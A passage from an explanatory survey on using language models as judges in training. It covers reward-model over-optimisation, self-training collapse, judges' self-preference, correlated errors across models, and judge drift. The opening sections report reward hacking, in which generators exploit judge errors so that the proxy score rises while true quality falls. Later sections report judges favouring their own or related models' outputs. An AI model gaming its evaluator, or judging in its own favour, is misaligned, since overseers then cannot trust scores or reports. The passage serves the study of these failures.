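A judge that never changes can't enter a self-confirming loop, but a generator can still exploit the judge's errors. This happened with OpenAI's early summaries and with over-trained Constitutional AI models, which produced boilerplate.

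The classic measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. One reward model took the place of people and labelled the training data, and other reward models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised answers against the learned models and tracked the score from the original one. The learned model's score kept rising, while the original's rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, their formula for the true gain is

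R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the generator has moved from its starting point. The constants α and β depend on the learned reward model (this β is unrelated to the earlier penalty). The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and training beyond that point makes the answers worse.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model did not measurably improve the true score at a given distance from it. Leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and related methods.

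The same pattern appears when rewards come from written checklists. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained this way on medical questions reached its best true score, 31.2%, around step 240. By step 600 its true score had fallen, while the training reward had climbed to 72%.

But an imperfect judge does not always produce this curve. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a judge that adds the same amount to every score is inaccurate but ranks all answers correctly, so choosing the answers it scores highest does no harm. A judge's errors matter when they favour answers that training can produce more of.

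More labels raise the best achievable true score, but very slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* describes using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and training smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true score grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the idealised form of this law, the 500-fold increase across that range raises the score by only about 40%. The distance a generator can safely move also grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

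If the number of comparisons grows exponentially, tripling every round, its logarithm increases by a fixed amount each round, so the peak gain grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Doubling the gain would eventually take about four times as many rounds. This rate is for labels from the same model that defines the truth, so a biased judge would do worse. The experiments chose among or reweighted finished answers rather than training a generator, so the exact rate may differ in practice.

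New labels on the generator's latest answers can help because they reveal mistakes that earlier labels did not cover. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

### Training on generated text

The term "model collapse" usually refers to the damage from training each new model on text written by the previous one, a separate problem that can happen without any judge or reward.

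Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, studied five small models over eleven generations, counting the original. At each step, a model trained on 3,000 texts it had written, with no human text mixed in, to produce the next generation. By the last generation, GPT-2 used 92% fewer question marks, 57% fewer parentheses and 56% fewer passive constructions, while words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. Some standard measures of complexity, such as the depth of grammatical structure, rose at the same time, so a developer who tracked only those averages might have thought the text was getting richer. The pattern did not appear when Liu trained a model on human text instead.

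Keeping the old data changes the outcome because it limits how much each new error counts. Suppose each model is nothing more than an estimate of how often sentences are questions, and every new batch of text adds a random error with variance *v*. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after *t* batches the variance is *t* × *v*. If the developer keeps every batch, the tenth is only a tenth of the data, so it moves the estimate by only a tenth of its error. The total variance is then

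v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²)

which never exceeds 1.65 × *v*. After 100 batches, the variance is 100 × *v* with replacement and 1.63 × *v* with accumulation. Real language models are far more complicated, but Liu cites earlier work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues showing that accumulating real data alongside generated data can reduce the damage.

Accumulation makes a steady loss grow much more slowly, but the loss still grows without limit. Suppose that each model also writes slightly fewer questions than its training data contain, by an amount *b*. If the first batch is human text, the loss after 100 batches is 99 × *b* with replacement, and *b* × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100), or about 4.2 × *b*, with accumulation.

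Another option is to recognise generated text and leave it out of the training data, for example by watermarking a model's output. Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026), in *Language Generation with Replay*, study this in an abstract game. A generator sees examples from an unknown language, some of which may be its own earlier outputs, and must eventually produce only new, valid sentences. Mixing in old outputs does no harm if a fixed number of examples would be enough for every possible language, but it can make success impossible if the number needed depends on the language. A genuine example may match something the generator has already written. If the generator ignores all such matches, it loses real information, and if it trusts them, it may learn from its own mistakes.

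Verification addresses those mistakes by filtering out false statements before the next round of training, as the judge did with wrong maths solutions in the earlier example. But it can't replace the old data, because a checker can only choose among the texts that the model still writes. If the model has stopped writing questions, filtering won't bring them back.

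## Whether a different model as judge solves the problem

Using a different judge could correct some of the mistakes that self-rewarding training reinforces. Tan and colleagues' ensemble is a partial step towards this, in which copies of one model vote together. How much a different judge helps depends on why the original one makes mistakes. If it overrates answers because they are its own, almost any other judge would be an improvement. But if the cause is faults that most models share, a replacement will make many of the same mistakes.

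### Measuring self-preference

The simplest way to measure self-preference is to count how often a judge prefers its own answer to one written by another model or a person. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that leading models rated their own text above text that human annotators considered equally good. All three models tested could also pick out their own writing more often than chance. When the researchers fine-tuned models to be better or worse at recognizing their own writing, self-preference rose and fell accordingly.

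Counting how often a judge prefers its own answers can be a misleading measure of self-preference, because the count also depends on how good those answers are. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own medical answers above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the eight judges as a group also put its answers first 69.3% of the time. The smaller of two Qwen models preferred its own answers in only 18.8% of comparisons, yet it ranked them higher than the other judges did.

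One solution is to test judges on questions with known answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models preferred their own answers more often, but that much of this preference was justified because the answers were right. The harmful cases, in which a judge chose its own wrong answer, occurred mostly on questions where the judge performed poorly.

Even those cases may not be self-preference, because a judge that can't solve a problem may also fail to recognise the solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's equally inferior answer to the same question. It counted as self-preference only the judge's preference for its own answer beyond its preference for the substitute. Across reproductions of four earlier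 studies, the judges' general difficulty with the questions accounted for on average 89.6% of the measured effect, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

Weak and strong judges differ, but the average doesn't show this. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 judges on everyday requests, where three other models decided which answer was better.

| Judge's size | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
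|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest judge was close to guessing, so it often chose bad answers but did not favour its own. The largest judge made fewer than half as many of these mistakes, but about half of those it made came from favouring its own answers. A stronger judge may therefore be more accurate overall and still favour its own answers more than a weaker one does.

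### Familiar text

A judge may favour its own writing without recognising it, possibly because the text is familiar. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a passage. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that nearly all the judges they tested gave higher ratings to text with low perplexity, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model, so this preference would lead it to favour them.

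How predictable a judge finds a text may explain nearly all of its self-preference on one task but leave much of it unexplained on another. If predictability were the only cause, self-preference should disappear among equally predictable texts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tests the outputs that each judge found most predictable. On a measure where 1 means no self-preference, the score was 1.03 for medical conversations but 1.48 for coding problems. On the coding problems, self-preference was also stronger when the judge correctly identified an output as its own.

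Style is part of what makes text familiar. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that the style of the answers and the judge's later training both influence self-preference. According to a literature survey by Żatuchin, rewriting both answers in one style reduced self-preference in that study by a third to a half.

### What remains after controlling for quality

The medical study controls for quality by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question with authorship hidden. The advantage for a judge's own answers averaged 1.22 positions, ranging from 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated consultations with patients, the average was only about 0.6.

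Removing the grading criteria made little difference. The judges favoured their own answers even without seeing the models' names, and revealing the names slightly reduced this self-preference, from 1.24 positions to 1.15 on the same questions. Physicians have not finished reviewing the answers, so the results can't show whether a judge or its rivals ranked an answer more accurately.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found a much less uniform pattern. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores out of 10 were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good answers from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other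 models' answers, and three showed no clear preference.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, for example, chose its own answer in both orders 74.1% of the time. In comparisons between two other models' answers, it chose a given answer in both orders 43.4% of the time, so its self-preference was 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a self-preference of −22.9 points.

Subtracting the rate for other models' answers corrects for judges that often choose by position. Yang and colleagues also intend it to remove general preferences for a style, but it can't do this fully, because the average rate depends on how often the judge decides the same way in both orders, not on which style it prefers. If a judge does so for 80% of pairs, the average answer wins both times in 40% of its comparisons. A judge that prefers bullet points and uses them in its own answers would therefore still appear to favour itself.

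Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing text. The same models scored the selections from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

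Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 scored its own 1.09 points higher, but nearly every other judge rated Kimi's selections highly too. The researchers excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores and controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges. They then found an average self-preference of 0.003 points.

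However, all ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another language model's, even when the label was false. On individual criteria, the difference was about 0.3 to 0.6 points. The medical study may have found the opposite because it used real model names, which a judge may associate with a reputation. In either case, a developer can avoid the effect of labels by not telling the judge who wrote an answer.

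### A shared taste for model-written text

In 2025, Laurito and colleagues published evidence of what they called "AI–AI bias". For each of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, they collected one description by a person and one by each of five language models. The same five models then chose between the human description and a model's, seeing each pair in both orders. The models chose model-written product descriptions much more often than human judges did.

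Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the same data to test whether the models favoured their own writing in particular. Five models each judged text generated by all five, which gives 25 combinations of generator and judge for each type of text. In five of these, the judge and the generator are the same model. The data contain 21,828 valid choices.

Some generators write more appealing text than others, and some judges choose model-written text more often, whichever model wrote it. These differences cancel out because every judge evaluates text from every generator. The own-model premium is the average for the five combinations in which a model judges its own text, minus the average for the other twenty.

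| Text | Judge's own model chosen over human | Other models chosen over human | Premium | 95% interval | Smallest premium with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 78.8% | 77.5% | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 | 0.045 |
| Paper abstracts | 60.5% | 61.5% | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 | 0.046 |
| Films | 67.4% | 62.0% | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 | 0.085 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 | 0.034 |

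A premium of 0.019 means that judges chose their own model's text 1.9 percentage points more often than expected. To see whether this could be chance, Żatuchin calculated the premium for all 120 ways of matching the judges to the generators. If authorship made no difference, the true matching should not stand out. Of the 120 matchings, 17 produced a premium at least as large as the true one. A generator's own model was its most favourable judge in only 4 of 15 cases.

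Across the three types of text, the averages for the 75 combinations varied about four times as much as they would if every choice were independent. The number of judges and generators therefore limits the precision more than the number of choices does, and treating the choices as independent would have made the combined premium look highly significant. The data were sufficient to detect a premium of 5 points 97% of the time, but they can't rule out one of 3 points or less.

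The shared preference was much larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. For GPT-3.5's descriptions, the models' rates were 55% to 76%, compared with 29% for people. Replacing one of these judges with another would therefore have left most of the difference from human judgment.

Position bias distorted individual results but did not hide a consistent preference among models for their own writing. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position for 72% of the products when the model-written description was its own, and for 26% when it was another model's. This made Llama appear to dislike its own writing. When Żatuchin counted only the products for which Llama made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own descriptions about as often as other models' descriptions.

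All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and they always compared a model's text with a person's. A judge that already prefers GPT-4's text 95% of the time has little room to show extra favour to its own. The medical study compared newer models directly with one another, which may be why it found a clear effect. (Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.)

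Using a different model from the same family as the judge may not avoid self-preference. Only two of Żatuchin's models came from the same company, which is too few to test this. But according to the survey, *Who Judges Matters* found a same-family advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points, excluding cases where a model judged its own answers.

### Changing the judge during training

These experiments measure judges' verdicts, and training on biased verdicts does not always produce a worse model. Lee and colleagues' generator improved even when the judge was the same model before training, so a model can improve without a different judge.

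In some experiments, changing the judge made little difference. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes training a model with each of three judges, using the same written grading criteria for each prompt. The resulting models were about equally good, although a Claude Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, and the model trained with it reached the length limit more often. *DRT* (2026) reports that repeating a full training run on visual reasoning with different judges had little effect on final accuracy. Two judges from other model families gave rewards that correlated with the original judge's at about 0.94.

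One method gave the judge criteria and the other gave it reference solutions. Such detailed guidance leaves less room for a judge's own preferences. It also means that two judges can agree because they have the same guidance, so their agreement doesn't show that the guidance is right.

The choice of judge matters more when the reward comes directly from a model's probabilities. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes rewarding an answer according to how predictable it is to another model. A Qwen base model trained with a Google Gemma model as its scorer beat its untrained version in 70% of comparisons. A scorer from the Qwen family worked less well. The researchers argue that a related scorer can only favour what the generator is already likely to produce, while an unrelated one adds information.

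A judge can also pass on traits that have nothing to do with the quality of the answers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this with text such as syllables and numbers. It measures how far the student absorbs the judge's hidden trait. The average effect was 0.016 when the judge was the same model as the student, and 0.002, indistinguishable from zero, when the judge came from another family. The students usually moved further from their starting point with the unrelated judge, so a lack of training does not explain the difference. The difference is statistically clear when more precise experiments are given more weight, but its uncertainty interval just includes zero when all experiments are weighted equally. This is some of the most direct evidence for using an unrelated judge, though it concerns hidden traits rather than ordinary preferences about answers.

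Li and colleagues found that a judge's excess preference for related students also depends on how those students learned from their teacher. Their 23.6% excess came from students trained on text the teacher had written. The excess was 5.2% when the teacher only chose between pairs of the student's answers and the student trained on those choices with DPO. A student therefore seems to pick up much less of a teacher's preferences from its choices than from its written answers. The excess grew with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, and there was no threshold below which it disappeared.

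The judges were no better than chance at identifying their students' answers, but a small classifier could tell three students' answers apart 82.4% of the time. In another test, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits reduced the excess from 17.5% to 9.0%, while changing only the wording reduced it to 11.2%. Changing the judge's prompt did not help, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced a measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

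### Mistakes that different models share

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by how often they give the same answer, after allowing for chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of five-option questions right. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both choose the same wrong option on 1%, so they agree 65% of the time. If they actually agree 86% of the time, their similarity is (0.86 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.6. (The full measure uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.)

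Nine language models judged answers from a range of models without seeing the answer key. They gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the two models actually scored 41% and 51%. Excluding the judge's own answers therefore doesn't guarantee a fair ranking.

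Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. On average, the smaller models were 79.2% accurate, and training on their labels raised the larger models' accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two models initially made different mistakes. This link was weaker, but still present, after the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy. The result suggests that a model can learn more from a supervisor that is less like it, although the labels here were answers to tasks rather than judgments of a generator's writing.

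Dissimilar models may be getting harder to find. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described a direct connection between the models. A different name or developer is therefore weak evidence that a judge will make different mistakes.

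### Why adding judges helps less than expected

A panel of judges can reduce self-preference because its members favour different models. If one of four judges ranks its own answer 1.2 positions too high and the other three rank it accurately, averaging the four rankings reduces the error to 0.3 positions. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found that all 12 models tested favoured their own image captions. A small ensemble of these judges reduced the bias without making the scores less accurate.

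Averaging can't remove an error the judges share. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 93% of the time. If the two weaker judges always make the same mistakes, they outvote the better judge whenever they disagree with it, and the majority is right only 80% of the time.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The vote could not show which model to trust on a given question.

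*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between two judges' errors. Under the formula for effective labels given earlier, nine such judges are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 2.56. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

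A specialised judging model's mistakes are not necessarily independent of those made by language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes 83 cases in which a specialised judging model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. On seven sets of graded answers, no panel of judges clearly beat its best single member.

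A developer who wants a panel should therefore compare the judges' mistakes on a set of trusted labels before paying for several of them, because a second judge that makes almost all the same errors as the first adds cost but little information.

### A separate judge ages

A generator changes as it trains, and a separate judge may not keep up. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with olympiad-style maths problems. They collected answers from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and newer ones, which solved 42% to 50%. They then trained judges to tell a right answer from a wrong one by the same model.

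Judges trained on the older models' answers did worse on the newer models' answers in all nine combinations of model and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop could be because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. To separate this from the effect of outdated training data, the researchers also trained judges on the newer answers and tested both sets of judges on the same pairs. The judges trained on newer answers did better every time, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

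Updating a judge did little harm to its performance on older answers, with changes ranging from a 3.3-point drop to a 2.1-point gain. Training an old judge further on newer answers gave about half the benefit of training one from scratch in one case, and nearly all of it in two others.

In some cases, new questions caused a larger drop than new answers. Judges did up to 10.2 points worse on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to questions they had seen. A pipeline that keeps generating new prompts would run into both problems.

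Singh and colleagues could easily update their judges because the maths problems came with known answers. For essays or advice, each update would need new human preferences or another model's verdicts. Collecting human preferences adds to the labelling that the judge was supposed to replace, and relying on another model's verdicts can pass that model's mistakes on to the judge.

When a model judges its own work, training updates the judge along with the generator, but the judge's standards can drift. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent compared its own attempts at programming tasks while it trained. Its agreement with an outside judge, Kimi K2.5, fell somewhat in the later stages, though the agent continued to improve. Software tests still determined whether a solution worked, which limited the damage a drifting judge could do.
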